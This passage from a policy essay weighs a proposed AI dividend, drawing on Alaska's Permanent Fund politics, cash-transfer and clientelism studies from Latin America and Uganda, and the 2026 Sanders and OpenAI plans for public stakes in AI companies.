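In 2017, Mike Dunleavy, a Republican state senator, introduced bills to pay every eligible Alaskan the roughly $1,030 that Walker had vetoed. The next year he ran for governor, promising full dividends and back payments for the years of cuts, and won.

Dunleavy could not deliver them. In 2019 he vetoed about $444 million of state spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska, while pressing for a dividend of about $3,000. Opponents started a campaign to recall him, and he restored some of the money. The dividend that year was $1,606. In later years he repeatedly proposed the formula amount and then signed budgets that paid much less.

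In his last attempt, he proposed a 2026 dividend of about $3,600, which would have taken more than $1.5 billion from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, the state's main rainy-day account, or about half its balance. Then war with Iran pushed up the price of oil, and in April the House Finance Committee voted 6–5 for a $3,800 dividend, with $1.4 billion coming from the reserve. But spending from the reserve requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers. According to KYUK's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026), the dividend would fall to about $1,500 under the plan if that vote failed. Committee members could therefore support $3,800 in an election year with little risk of having to pay it.

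The journalist Larry Persily wrote in the Peninsula Clarion's *Time to stop playing games with politically rich dividend* (2026) that such votes let legislators campaign on generosity and blame the other party when the dividend shrinks. The dividend soon shrank to $1,500 in the budget that the full House passed on 13 April, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Senate leaders held out for $1,000 despite high oil prices. The final budget added $200 for energy costs.

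The promise did not win the next election for governor either. Bernadette Wilson, a Republican endorsed by President Trump, promised dividends so large that they would probably have broken the 5 per cent limit. KNBA's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins leads in Alaska governor's race* (2026) reported that Kreiss-Tomkins, who had voted for a state income tax in 2017, led the first count by 49 per cent to her 29. He is due to take office on 7 December. The result doesn't prove that voters no longer want large dividends, because the three Republican candidates had about half the vote between them, one of them attacked Wilson's dividend plan, and voters were also worried about school closures and high prices.

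### What politicians could and could not change

The principal has been the hardest part to spend. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 votes in the House and 14 in the Senate (Ballotpedia's *Alaska 2026 ballot measures*), before it can go to the voters, and citizens can't put one on the ballot. The three-quarters rule also protected the Constitutional Budget Reserve in 2026. The 5 per cent limit is weaker. In 2024 most Republicans on the House Finance Committee initially backed a plan to exceed it by about $800 million to pay a dividend of more than $3,000, but the committee then voted the plan down (The Alaska Current's *In a bizarre twist, House Finance Committee backs down from full PFD* (2024)).

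Even the principal can lose real value without any breach of its constitutional protection. It does not keep investment gains once the corporation sells an asset, so inflation gradually erodes it unless the legislature transfers money from the earnings reserve to compensate. In the financial year that ended in June 2026, the legislature appropriated nothing for this transfer, which APFC (2026) estimated at $1.5 billion.

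The difficulty of amending Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but it has also kept the dividend out of the constitution. Representative Austerman tried to guarantee the dividend there in the late 1990s with *Proposing amendments to the Constitution of the State of Alaska*. Wielechowski's 2015 amendment would have made the existing formula a minimum. Dunleavy's version, which Lacey Sanders (2026) of his budget office presented in February, would have split the withdrawal from the fund equally between dividends and government. Legislators have never sent voters an amendment that guarantees a dividend, perhaps because many want to be free to spend the money on something else.

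The corporation's trustees want a different amendment. They would merge the two accounts into a single protected fund and write a withdrawal limit into the constitution. That would close the gap in the fund's protection against inflation and stop a simple majority from emptying the earnings reserve. But politicians would still set the payment each year unless the amendment also fixed the dividend's share.

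### Work and poverty

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) tests whether Alaska's dividend made recipients work less, as many people expect of a universal payment. It compares employment in Alaska with employment in a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments began in 1982. If the dividend discouraged work, Alaska's employment should have fallen below that of the mix after the payments began.

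Alaska's dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 per cent. Jones and Marinescu think some people cut their hours, but that recipients' spending created jobs for others. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, where extra local spending should help most.

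The payment also reduced poverty. *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), by Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, compared family incomes with and without the dividend and estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the official poverty line each year, depending on its size. The economist Scott Goldsmith, whose work Wielechowski's file cites, reported that between the early 1980s and the early 2000s Alaska was the only state where the income of the poorest fifth grew faster (25 per cent) than that of the richest fifth (10 per cent). He considered the dividend one reason poverty fell, and an especially important one in rural areas with few paid jobs. The comparison of income groups can't separate the dividend's effect from the effects of other changes in Alaska over those twenty years.

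All of these results come from a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year, which nearly everyone received on top of other income. They are good evidence that a modest AI dividend would not lead large numbers of people to stop working. They don't show how people would behave, or how much political power they would have, if the dividend were most of their income.

### Who guards the fund

Supporters say the dividend protects the fund by giving every Alaskan a reason to watch it. Wielechowski's file lists "a constituency to watch over government expenditures of the Fund" among the dividend's effects.

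The best evidence for this comes from September 1999, when the state asked voters whether it should use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget after paying dividends. About 83 per cent voted no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians left the earnings alone for most of the next two decades.

That constituency has been much less effective since the oil price fell. The 2018 law did roughly what voters had rejected in 1999, and only about 18 per cent of the withdrawal for the financial year that ended in June 2026 went to dividends. The people who care most about the dividend have also sometimes been careless with the fund. The plans for a full payment in 2024 and 2026 would have overdrawn the fund or spent half of the state's other savings. Voters who watch their cheque may punish a governor for cutting it, but they have less reason to notice a missing $1.5 billion transfer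 to the principal.

Critics such as Persily are right that politicians now use the dividend to bid for votes, and a large dividend would leave less for schools. But these bids have mostly failed, and a growing share of the fund's earnings has gone to government instead of dividends. Public services have still not done well. Stone (2026) reported in *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wins race for Alaska governor, replaces a Republican* that, by the time of the 2026 election, rising costs and fairly flat state funding had led to school closures and bigger classes. Lower oil revenue had squeezed both services and dividends.

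Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980, the same year the legislature first voted for a dividend, and it has no state sales tax. Cutting the dividend was therefore the easiest way to raise money when oil revenue fell. A cut works like a tax that takes the same number of dollars from every person. In 2026 the basic dividend was $1,000, about $2,650 less per person than under the formula, or $10,600 less for a family of four. That is 21 per cent of a $50,000 income and 2 per cent of a $500,000 one. Keithley (2026) argues against the cuts in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* on the grounds that they fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families. High earners would lose the most from an income tax and lose the least, as a share of income, from a smaller dividend. They also tend to have more influence over legislators.

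Alaska offers some support for the hope behind oil-to-cash, that people will question public spending more closely when they can see what it costs them. Every spring, Alaskans argue openly about whether another thousand dollars per person would do more good as dividends or as school funding. This debate acts as a check on the government, though it hasn't produced a lasting agreement.

Norway's experience suggests that a fund can survive without a dividend to give citizens a reason to defend it. Its Government Pension Fund Global, which holds the state's oil savings, pays citizens nothing directly. Money withdrawn from the fund goes into the national budget. Under a guideline, the government should spend, over time, only the fund's expected real return, which it now puts at 3 per cent a year. Parliament can spend more in a recession, and it could abandon the guideline by an ordinary vote.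 Norway's savings therefore have weaker legal protection than Alaska's principal, yet governments of different parties have broadly followed the guideline since 2001. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so a fall in oil revenue doesn't force the state to choose between funding schools and paying a dividend.

Norway's fund invests only abroad. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares on average, spread over thousands of companies, and its rules bar it from holding more than 10 per cent of the votes in any one of them. This spreads the risk and gives politicians little chance to use the fund to favour or run firms at home. The 50 per cent stake in American AI companies that Bernie Sanders proposes would concentrate the risk in one industry and give politicians more power over domestic firms, even if it paid a dividend like Alaska's.

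## Cash-transfer programmes and the votes they win

Alaska's governor can shrink everyone's dividend but cannot withhold it from an individual critic. In many poorer countries, local politicians can deny a critic food, medicine or a job, and political scientists have spent decades studying when this wins votes. Economists have also run experiments on benefits that politicians could not withdraw. Some of those benefits won the government support, while others seem to have lost it votes.

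### Which voters parties court

The standard starting point is Avinash Dixit and John Londregan's model in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics* (1996). In the model, two parties compete by promising money to groups of voters. Each voter also prefers one party for other reasons, such as religion or ideology, and switches only if the other party offers enough extra money to outweigh that preference.

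A party wins the most votes per dollar from groups with many members who are nearly indifferent between the parties, since a small sum can change their votes. Parties also make offers to poor groups, because an extra $100 means far more to someone living on $1,000 a year than to someone living on $50,000. The poorer voter will therefore set aside a stronger political preference to get it.

The prediction changes if one party is better than its rival at getting benefits to a particular group. A party with a worker on every street of a neighbourhood knows who needs what and wastes little, so it may do best by directing benefits to its loyal supporters. Dixit and Londregan associate this strategy with the old political machines in American cities.

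In this model, voters respond to politicians' promises, politicians keep those promises, and nobody loses a benefit because of how they voted. Susan Stokes pointed out in *Perverse Accountability* (2005) that a voter could take a party's food parcel and then vote for its opponent. A party that gives benefits in return for votes needs a way to prevent this. Stokes argued that the party can punish these voters later because it deals with them repeatedly.

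### What a patron needs

Medina and Stokes (2007), in *Monopoly and monitoring*, argue that a patron's power depends on both controlling something that clients cannot easily get elsewhere and being able to see, at least roughly, how those clients behave. Even a town's only employer can't single out disloyal workers without some idea of how they voted.

In a small city in north-eastern Argentina, a local magnate owned petrol stations, a transport company and other businesses. The magnate helped a fellow party member become mayor in 1995, but found the new mayor too independent and backed a rival in 1999. The mayor was popular, but supporters felt pressure to vote for the magnate's candidate, and the mayor lost. In Naples and Palermo in the 1950s and 1960s, the Christian Democratic Party gave out public jobs for votes. An employee's promotion depended on the influence of the politician who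 had recommended them, and that influence depended on how many personal votes the politician had won.

The magnate would have kept the petrol stations whoever won, whereas a Neapolitan politician who lost an election had fewer jobs to give. A company that controlled an AI system people could not do without would be more like the magnate. Voters can remove an official who misuses control of AI, unless they are too afraid of losing access to try.

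The secret ballot makes monitoring voters harder but does not end it. Brazil's electronic voting machines hide individual choices, so many people prove their loyalty in public instead, by flying a candidate's flag over the house or wearing a sticker. These displays are credible because they are risky, since a politician who wins can later refuse help to anyone who backed the loser.

### The price of disloyalty, with invented numbers

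A small calculation shows how control and monitoring combine. It is an illustration, and the figures do not come from any country. Suppose a household receives a benefit worth $B$ dollars a year. If it lost the benefit, it could fall back on an outside option worth $O$. Openly supporting the opposition raises the chance of losing the benefit by $p$. The expected cost of disloyalty is then

$$L = p\,(B - O)$$

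Suppose the household would give up at most $150 a year to support the party it prefers. It speaks up if $L$ is below $150 and keeps quiet if $L$ is above.

| Situation | $B$ | $O$ | $p$ | $L$ | What the household does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | $600 | 0.25 | $100 | Supports the opposition |
| The alternative supplier closes | $1,000 | $200 | 0.25 | $200 | Keeps quiet |
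| The patron watches more closely | $1,000 | $600 | 0.50 | $200 | Keeps quiet |
| A larger benefit under a binding rule | $2,000 | $200 | 0 | $0 | Supports the opposition |

When the alternative supplier closes, the patron gains power without spending another cent. In the last row, the benefit has doubled and the household has little else to live on, but the patron has no power over its vote, because officials must pay everyone who qualifies. (They could still cut everyone's payment at once.)

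The calculation probably understates the pressure on a poor family, for whom losing $800 might mean going hungry. The pressure also depends on the household's own guess at $p$, so a rumour that the party keeps lists may be enough to create it. Since one vote almost never decides an election, many people would give up far less than $150 to cast theirs freely.

### Rewards for the government in Uruguay

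People may also support a government simply because it helped them. The best evidence comes from Uruguay, where a left-wing coalition, the Frente Amplio, took office in March 2005 after a severe economic crisis. It launched a temporary programme, PANES, which paid poor households about $70 a month, more than half the average income applicants had reported beforehand. Nearly a tenth of the country's households received the payments. Officials predicted each applicant's income from facts such as education, overcrowding and possessions, and paid those whose predicted income fell below a cut-off.

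*Government transfers and political support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared households just below the eligibility cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were alike in almost everything except the payment. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. Support was high in both groups, at roughly 91 per cent among eligible households and 77 per cent among the others.

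Fear is an unlikely explanation. Officials followed the score in almost every case, and researchers worked out the formula only after interviewers had collected the data, so neither applicants nor party workers could have gamed it. PANES had binding criteria but failed the test of publishing them, because the ministry kept the formula secret until the programme had ended, so a rejected family could not check the decision.

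In early 2008, a few months after PANES ended, former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more favourable to the government. By then both groups were equally likely to receive the cash scheme that replaced it, although former recipients still had food cards that newcomers were waiting for. Manacorda and colleagues think voters took the payments as a sign of whose side the government was on and expected similar treatment in future, but they could not rule out simple gratitude. Their evidence is limited to survey opinions because Uruguay held no national election in those years.

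### The dispute over Mexico

Mexico's Progresa programme for poor mothers provides data on actual votes. It was worth about $35 a month on average, roughly a quarter of a poor rural household's income. Its designers had good reason to keep politicians away from it, because the social fund that preceded it had done more for the ruling party, the PRI, than for the poor. They created a new agency that bypassed state governors, and they delayed the launch until a month after the 1997 congressional elections. Later budgets banned any expansion in the six months before an election, a safeguard that could also be applied to free AI accounts. Everything sent to recipients carried a notice that payments did not depend on any party or vote.

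To evaluate Progresa, officials randomly chose 320 villages to start in September 1998 and 186 to wait until January 2000. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) used this lottery to study the presidential election of July 2000. By then the first group had been in the programme for 21 months and the second for six. Turnout was 5.3 percentage points higher in areas with early villages, and the PRI's share of the voting-age population was 3.7 percentage points higher, while the opposition's vote did not change. Progresa seemed to have brought out people who would otherwise not have voted.

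De La O argued that threats could not explain this. Both groups of villages were receiving money by election day, so a party could have threatened recipients in either group. The parties also sent similar numbers of observers to polling places in both sets of villages.

Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, found serious errors in De La O's data. Mexico reports votes by precinct, and De La O had matched villages to precincts largely by name, although the census and electoral offices often used different names for the same place. The matching put a city of more than 100,000 people in a San Luis Potosí precinct that contained six hamlets with a total of 97 inhabitants. Imai and colleagues located the villages by their coordinates and found that the population figure was wrong in 71 per cent of the precincts in the original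 sample. With corrected data, the effects on turnout and on the PRI's vote were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also ran their own experiment on Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance scheme. They paired 148 areas and randomly selected one in each pair for a drive to enrol people before the 2006 election. The governing party did no better in the selected areas. In a simple comparison, its vote share was 0.9 percentage points lower there, with a 95 per cent range from about 5 points lower to 3 points higher. Only some residents enrolled because of the drive, so the experiment could have missed an effect of several points among those who did.

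The correction is convincing, so De La O's result is no longer good evidence that Progresa won votes. It gives less support to Imai and colleagues' general conclusion that programmes of this kind have no effect on support for incumbents, because the Progresa lottery compared 21 months of payments with six, and recipients may have been almost as grateful after six months as after 21. Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, also found no effect in 2000 or 2012, and a negative effect in the close election of 2006.

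The PRI lost the presidency in 2000, and the new government, led by its right-wing rival, kept the programme and later extended it to the cities. Families who had worried that their payments depended on the PRI could see that they did not. In Brazil too, cash transfers seem to have helped whichever party was in power. Zucco's *When Payouts Pay Off* reports that in three presidential elections from 2002 to 2010, the governing party's candidate did better where more people received transfers, even though the governing party changed during that period. However, according to Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, larger benefits there raised turnout but brought incumbents little lasting support, and voters appeared to punish incumbents for lost benefits.

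### Grants in Uganda

If dependence keeps people loyal, a government might lose votes by giving them grants that make them independent. Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala tested this in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (2018). In 2008 Uganda's government invited groups of young people to propose small businesses. In a lottery, 265 of 535 eligible groups won one-time grants of nearly $400 per person.

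After four years, the grants had raised recipients' earnings by 38 per cent. Recipients were no more likely than non-recipients to support the ruling party, and they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition.

Blattman and his colleagues suggest that people with their own income no longer needed to trade their votes for favours. But recipients may have credited somebody else for the money, and working in groups may have drawn them into politics. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

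### Water cisterns in north-eastern Brazil

A study of water tanks in Brazil comes closer to isolating the effect of dependence, because the politicians whose votes it measured had no part in providing the tanks. The country's semi-arid zone is home to more than 28 million people, many of them poor farmers who face repeated droughts. When water runs out or a child falls ill, they often ask a local politician for help. In 2012, an election year, 21 per cent of the people in the study asked a candidate for a private benefit. A third of these requests concerned health care and a quarter water.

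Politicians out of office were a poor alternative to those in power for people seeking help. In the year after the election, 3.9 per cent of people in the comparison group received something they had requested from a politician in office, compared with only 0.4 per cent for politicians out of office.

Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, worked with a Brazilian non-governmental organisation that builds household cisterns, concrete tanks that store up to 16,000 litres of rain from the roof and cost about $1,000 each. A foreign development agency paid for them, and local politicians had no say in who got one. The researchers found 1,308 households without a reliable supply of drinking water, in 425 clusters of neighbours across 40 municipalities. They randomly assigned 189 clusters to receive cisterns and left the other 236 as a comparison group.

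In the clusters assigned cisterns, the share of people who asked politicians for favours fell by 3 percentage points, or 17 per cent. It fell by nearly as much when the researchers left out requests for water, so families with cisterns also asked less often for medicine and other help. The decline continued into the year after the election.

The whole effect came from people who were probably already in clientelist relationships. Bobonis and colleagues could not observe these relationships directly, so they used talking to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign began as a sign of one. Among people who did so, requests fell by 10.9 percentage points, or 38 per cent. The cisterns made no detectable difference among everyone else.

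To measure the effect on votes, the researchers compared voting machines in the same polling place that happened to serve different numbers of people assigned cisterns. They could do this because Brazilian authorities assign each voter to a particular machine and publish the results for every machine. The comparison used 909 machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor was running again. Each additional person assigned a cistern reduced the mayor's count by about 0.10 votes and raised the challengers' total by about the same amount, while turnout did not change. This means a person assigned a cistern was about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for the mayor.

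The vote estimate is less secure than the one for requests. It required adjustments for neighbours and relatives whose votes the cisterns might also have influenced, and the increase for challengers is only weakly significant. But many families assigned a cistern had not received one by the end of 2012, and a fifth of the comparison group had got one elsewhere. Both would tend to hide an effect. Three other researchers reproduced the results in 2023, as Bobonis and colleagues note in their reply to them.

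The best explanation is that people with a secure supply of water had less need to stay on good terms with the mayor. Several other explanations fit poorly. Recipients did not think worse of their mayor's honesty or competence, and politicians visited them as often as before and offered them as many handouts.

Bobonis and colleagues treat clientelism as informal insurance, in which a vote is the premium and a request for medicine is a claim. This explains why the cisterns changed votes more than they changed requests, since people pay insurance premiums every year but claim only when something goes wrong. Bobonis and colleagues add in an appendix that politicians who sell this kind of protection gain from undermining public policies that would protect the poor without their help. An allocating body that wanted loyalty would have the same reason to keep other sources of AI scarce.

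Households with cisterns also used them to store water brought by truck, and in the driest places they received about 4,000 litres of it in 2012. Whoever controlled the trucks still had some power over these families, though a family with a full tank could wait weeks before asking for more.

### Paying mayors and paying households

Other research from Brazil suggests that central money can strengthen or weaken local politicians, depending on who receives it. The federal government gives municipalities grants that jump at fixed population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more than an almost identical town just below it. In a 2013 article in the *American Economic Review*, Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini used these jumps to study the effects of larger grants. They found that larger grants led to more corruption, measured from federal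 audits of randomly chosen towns, and to less educated candidates for mayor.

Their explanation is that a mayor with a windfall can steal some of it and still provide enough to satisfy voters. Office then becomes more attractive to people who want to steal, whose other career prospects tend to be worse. Oil revenue may affect national governments in a similar way.

Bolsa Família, Brazil's largest cash-transfer programme, sent federal money directly to poor families, so mayors had little chance to take credit for it or threaten to stop it. *Cash Transfers, Clientelism, and Political Enfranchisement* (Anderson Frey, 2019) compares similar municipalities where the programme reached different shares of the poor. Where coverage was higher, sitting mayors lost some of their advantage, elections became more competitive and better-qualified candidates ran. Mayors also moved spending towards health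 and education, presumably because favours no longer won as many votes.

Frey's finding is compatible with Zucco's. Bolsa Família could help the president, who got the credit for it, while weakening mayors whose favours families no longer needed. A national AI dividend might likewise make people less dependent on local employers and politicians while increasing support for whoever runs the national government.

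### Gratitude and fear

Voting for a government that has raised one's income is an ordinary part of democracy. Voters are supposed to judge governments by results, and a party that expects this has a reason to help people. In Uruguay, recipients who preferred the opposition kept their payments, which distinguishes the programme from vote-buying, although critics of cash programmes often treat any gain for the incumbent that way.

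Gratitude for a benefit and fear of losing it both raise the government's vote, so election results alone can't separate them. Making the benefit permanent is a better test. Grateful people have just as much reason to support the government once nobody can take the benefit away, but frightened people can then vote as they like. The cisterns fit the pattern for fear. Uruguay fits the pattern for gratitude, because support remained high after the payments had stopped and officials had no discretion over who received them.

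Gratitude can still help a party entrench itself. In Uruguay, a 12-point gain among a tenth of households would add only about 1.2 points nationally, even if it all turned into votes. An AI dividend would go to everyone, so a government that introduced it could hope for a far larger gain, especially if the first payment arrived just before an election. But an opposition party can win over voters who are merely grateful by promising to keep the payment, as successive Mexican governments did with Progresa. It is much harder to reassure people who think they will be punished for supporting the opposition.

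### From poor villages to rich countries

The recipients in these studies were very poor, and the sums were large to them. A payment of $1,000 a year would be a small part of most incomes in a rich country, and a threat to withdraw it would change few votes. Like the Alaskan studies, these experiments do not show what would happen if a dividend were nearly all of a family's income. Recipients in Uganda gained independence by using a single grant to start businesses and then living on what they earned, which would not be possible if nobody needed their labour.

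The cistern study was also too small to provoke a response from politicians. An average of 14 cisterns were built per municipality, in places with about 49,000 people each, and Bobonis and colleagues warn that politicians might change their methods if a programme reached many more people. A mayor facing thousands of newly independent voters could offer better services, as the mayors in Frey's study did, or look for something else that people needed. National governments and AI companies would have more ways to respond than a mayor in rural Brazil.

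Monitoring would also differ. A Brazilian mayor has to infer loyalty from flags and stickers, but the provider of a hosted AI model handles what its users write, which can include their political opinions. The provider could easily identify critics unless law or technical design prevented it. In the illustration, that would raise $p$ even if the benefit stayed the same.

Finally, these studies measure votes and political opinions, while many AI benefits would go to companies, universities and newspapers. These organisations influence politics by lobbying, publishing research and criticising officials in public, so a secret ballot can't protect them as it protects a villager who votes against the mayor. A laboratory that needs next year's compute credits might hesitate to put its name to a report attacking the agency that grants them.

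## Proposals for a public stake in American AI companies

The best-known American plans for an AI dividend would fund it with shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Either plan would make the government part-owner of companies that it also regulates, buys from and sometimes takes to court. The research on mayors and voters was about power over the people who receive a benefit, but whoever controls a fund of company shares could also have power over the companies.

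### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders published the text of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. The bill would impose a tax that companies would pay in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. The Treasury would then own half of the 200 shares. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

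The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill defines AI businesses broadly, including large data centres, makers of the chips inside them, robotics firms and developers of any model whose training took at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI work, and the tax would then fall only on the AI part. Amazon, for example, would have to separate its data centres from its retail business. Ninety days is very little time for this. AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, took two years to complete the break-up it agreed to in January 1982.

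Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the fund would also receive a new share for every share a company issued later, including those it gave to employees. In its latest funding round, in November, OpenAI raised $15 billion from investors who valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to issue $15 billion of shares to the investors and another $15 billion to the fund for free. The free shares would have reduced the total value of the existing shares by $15 billion. The fund would already have owned half of those existing shares, so private shareholders would have lost about $7.5 billion to it.

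This would make selling shares an expensive way to raise money. A rich company can pay for new data centres out of its profits, but a young competitor usually needs investors. The bill might therefore protect some of the companies that Sanders wants to restrain.

Sanders justifies taking so much by arguing that AI is a public resource, because companies trained their models on other people's books, songs and code without permission. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the comparison with oil funds. Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, he says in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders's argument also fits companies that trained language models on people's writing much better than it fits chip manufacturers, but the bill would take half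 of both.

### What OpenAI has offered

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, as a "starting point for discussion". One idea is a Public Wealth Fund, described in a passage reprinted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the initial money would come from. The passage contains nothing about votes, board seats or who would run the fund.

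Reports emerged in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed that every leading American developer give 5 per cent of its stock to a fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware described the proposal in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which relied on reporting by the Financial Times.

At the time, OpenAI was waiting for the White House to decide when it could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who thought the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Ethan Zuckerman asks whether the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. But Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been pitching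 a government stake in private well before Sanders went public with his plan, so the July delay can't be the whole explanation.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Public share | 50 per cent, including half of later share issues | 5 per cent, in the July talks |
| Companies | All with more than $200 million a year from AI | Leading American developers |
| Votes and board seats | Half the votes, and as many seats as they can win | Not specified |
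| Who runs the fund | A commission of seven | Not specified |
| What the fund holds | Shares in AI companies | Shares in AI companies and in firms that use AI |
| Yearly payout | 5 per cent of the fund's value, if Congress votes for it | Returns could go to citizens, with no amount given |

### What each person would receive

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund in a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. With a fund worth $7 trillion and a population of roughly 340 million, the sum is

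$$\frac{\$7\text{ trillion} \times 0.05}{340\text{ million}} \approx \$1{,}029$$

A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI alone would pay far less. The company's valuation rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The stake would now be worth $62.5 billion, and paying out 5 per cent of that would give each person about $9. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent of its shares, each person would get about $103.

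All of these figures depend on the fund having cash to pay out. The bill bars payments that would force the fund to sell shares. The money would therefore have to come from dividends the companies pay their shareholders, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

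Half of OpenAI would be worth $625 billion, so the company's part of the yearly payout would be $31.25 billion. Because a company pays the same dividend on every share of a given class, and private investors would own the other half, OpenAI would have to distribute $62.5 billion a year for the fund to get that amount. Its revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion at a yearly rate, and it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. Profitable chipmakers could cover some of the shortfall, but the first payments would probably be well below $1,000.

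The case for taking shares is still reasonable. A tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI today, whereas shares would give the public part of any profits it makes later. The public would also gain if the company's value rose, but it would receive no money until the company paid dividends or the shares were sold.

Even if the cash arrived, nobody would have a right to it, because the bill only authorises the payout. Congress would need to pass another law each year to spend the money. It would also decide who qualifies and how much goes to payments to individuals instead of health care, education or housing. Even in Alaska, where state law sets a formula for the dividend, legislators stopped following it once money was short.

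A payment of this size would give the government little hold over most Americans. The votes attached to the shares would matter more.

### What half the votes could do

Many technology founders control their companies through special shares that carry extra votes. Sanders's fund would receive half of every class of shares, including these. In a hypothetical company, there are 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 20 special shares with ten votes each. All 120 shares have an equal claim on profits.

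| What the government takes | Public share of profits | Public votes | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Half of each class, as in the bill | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Half of the company, all in ordinary shares | 50% | 29% | 48% |
| Half of the company, all in non-voting shares | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 5 per cent of the company, in ordinary shares | 5% | 2% | 65% |

The public would receive the same income in each of the middle three rows, but the founder would keep full control in only one of them. A 5 per cent stake like the one OpenAI discussed would carry 5 per cent of this company's votes if it came equally from every class of share, 2 per cent if it came in ordinary shares and none if it came in non-voting shares. Nobody has published which kind of shares OpenAI had in mind.

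With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority. It could often pass decisions too, because some shareholders never vote. Sanders wrote in June about equal representation on each company's board, but the commission would be required to fill as many seats as its votes allowed. At a company where shareholders elect each director separately, that might be nearly every seat.

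Directors normally have a duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The fund's directors would instead have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so harmed the company, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. These goals will often conflict. Laying off staff might keep a company solvent, and delaying a model for safety tests might lose customers to a competitor. Since the bill doesn't rank the goals, the commissioners would have wide discretion, and a company expecting their opposition would struggle to predict what they would accept.

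Investors would presumably pay less for shares in a company run this way. The $7 trillion estimate uses market values from before any such change, so the fund might be worth less than that from the start.

Politicians could not use non-voting shares to pick directors or stop a product. But a government that held them would still gain whenever the company's profits rose, so it would have nearly as much reason to protect the company from competitors and regulators as a government with voting shares.

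### Who would choose the commissioners

The president would nominate the seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, but the president could choose only from lists written by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists, including the one for the chair, and the Speaker of the House would write the other three. For five of the seats, the leaders would have to consult senior members of both parties on a relevant committee, but minority party members could not block a name.

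No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but a president could fill the other seats with sympathetic independents. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a Senate majority leader who submitted a single name for each seat would have a very strong influence over four of the seven commissioners.

Sanders's commissioners would each serve five years. Their terms would not be staggered, so the first seven would leave at about the same time and one president could replace them all. Many commissions stagger terms to prevent this. Until their terms ended, the president could dismiss the commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same one for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of lenders.

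The bill would do more to keep AI companies from buying influence. Commissioners could not own shares in them, have worked for one in the previous two years or take a job with one for five years after leaving office. They would also have to publish the fund's shareholder votes every quarter.

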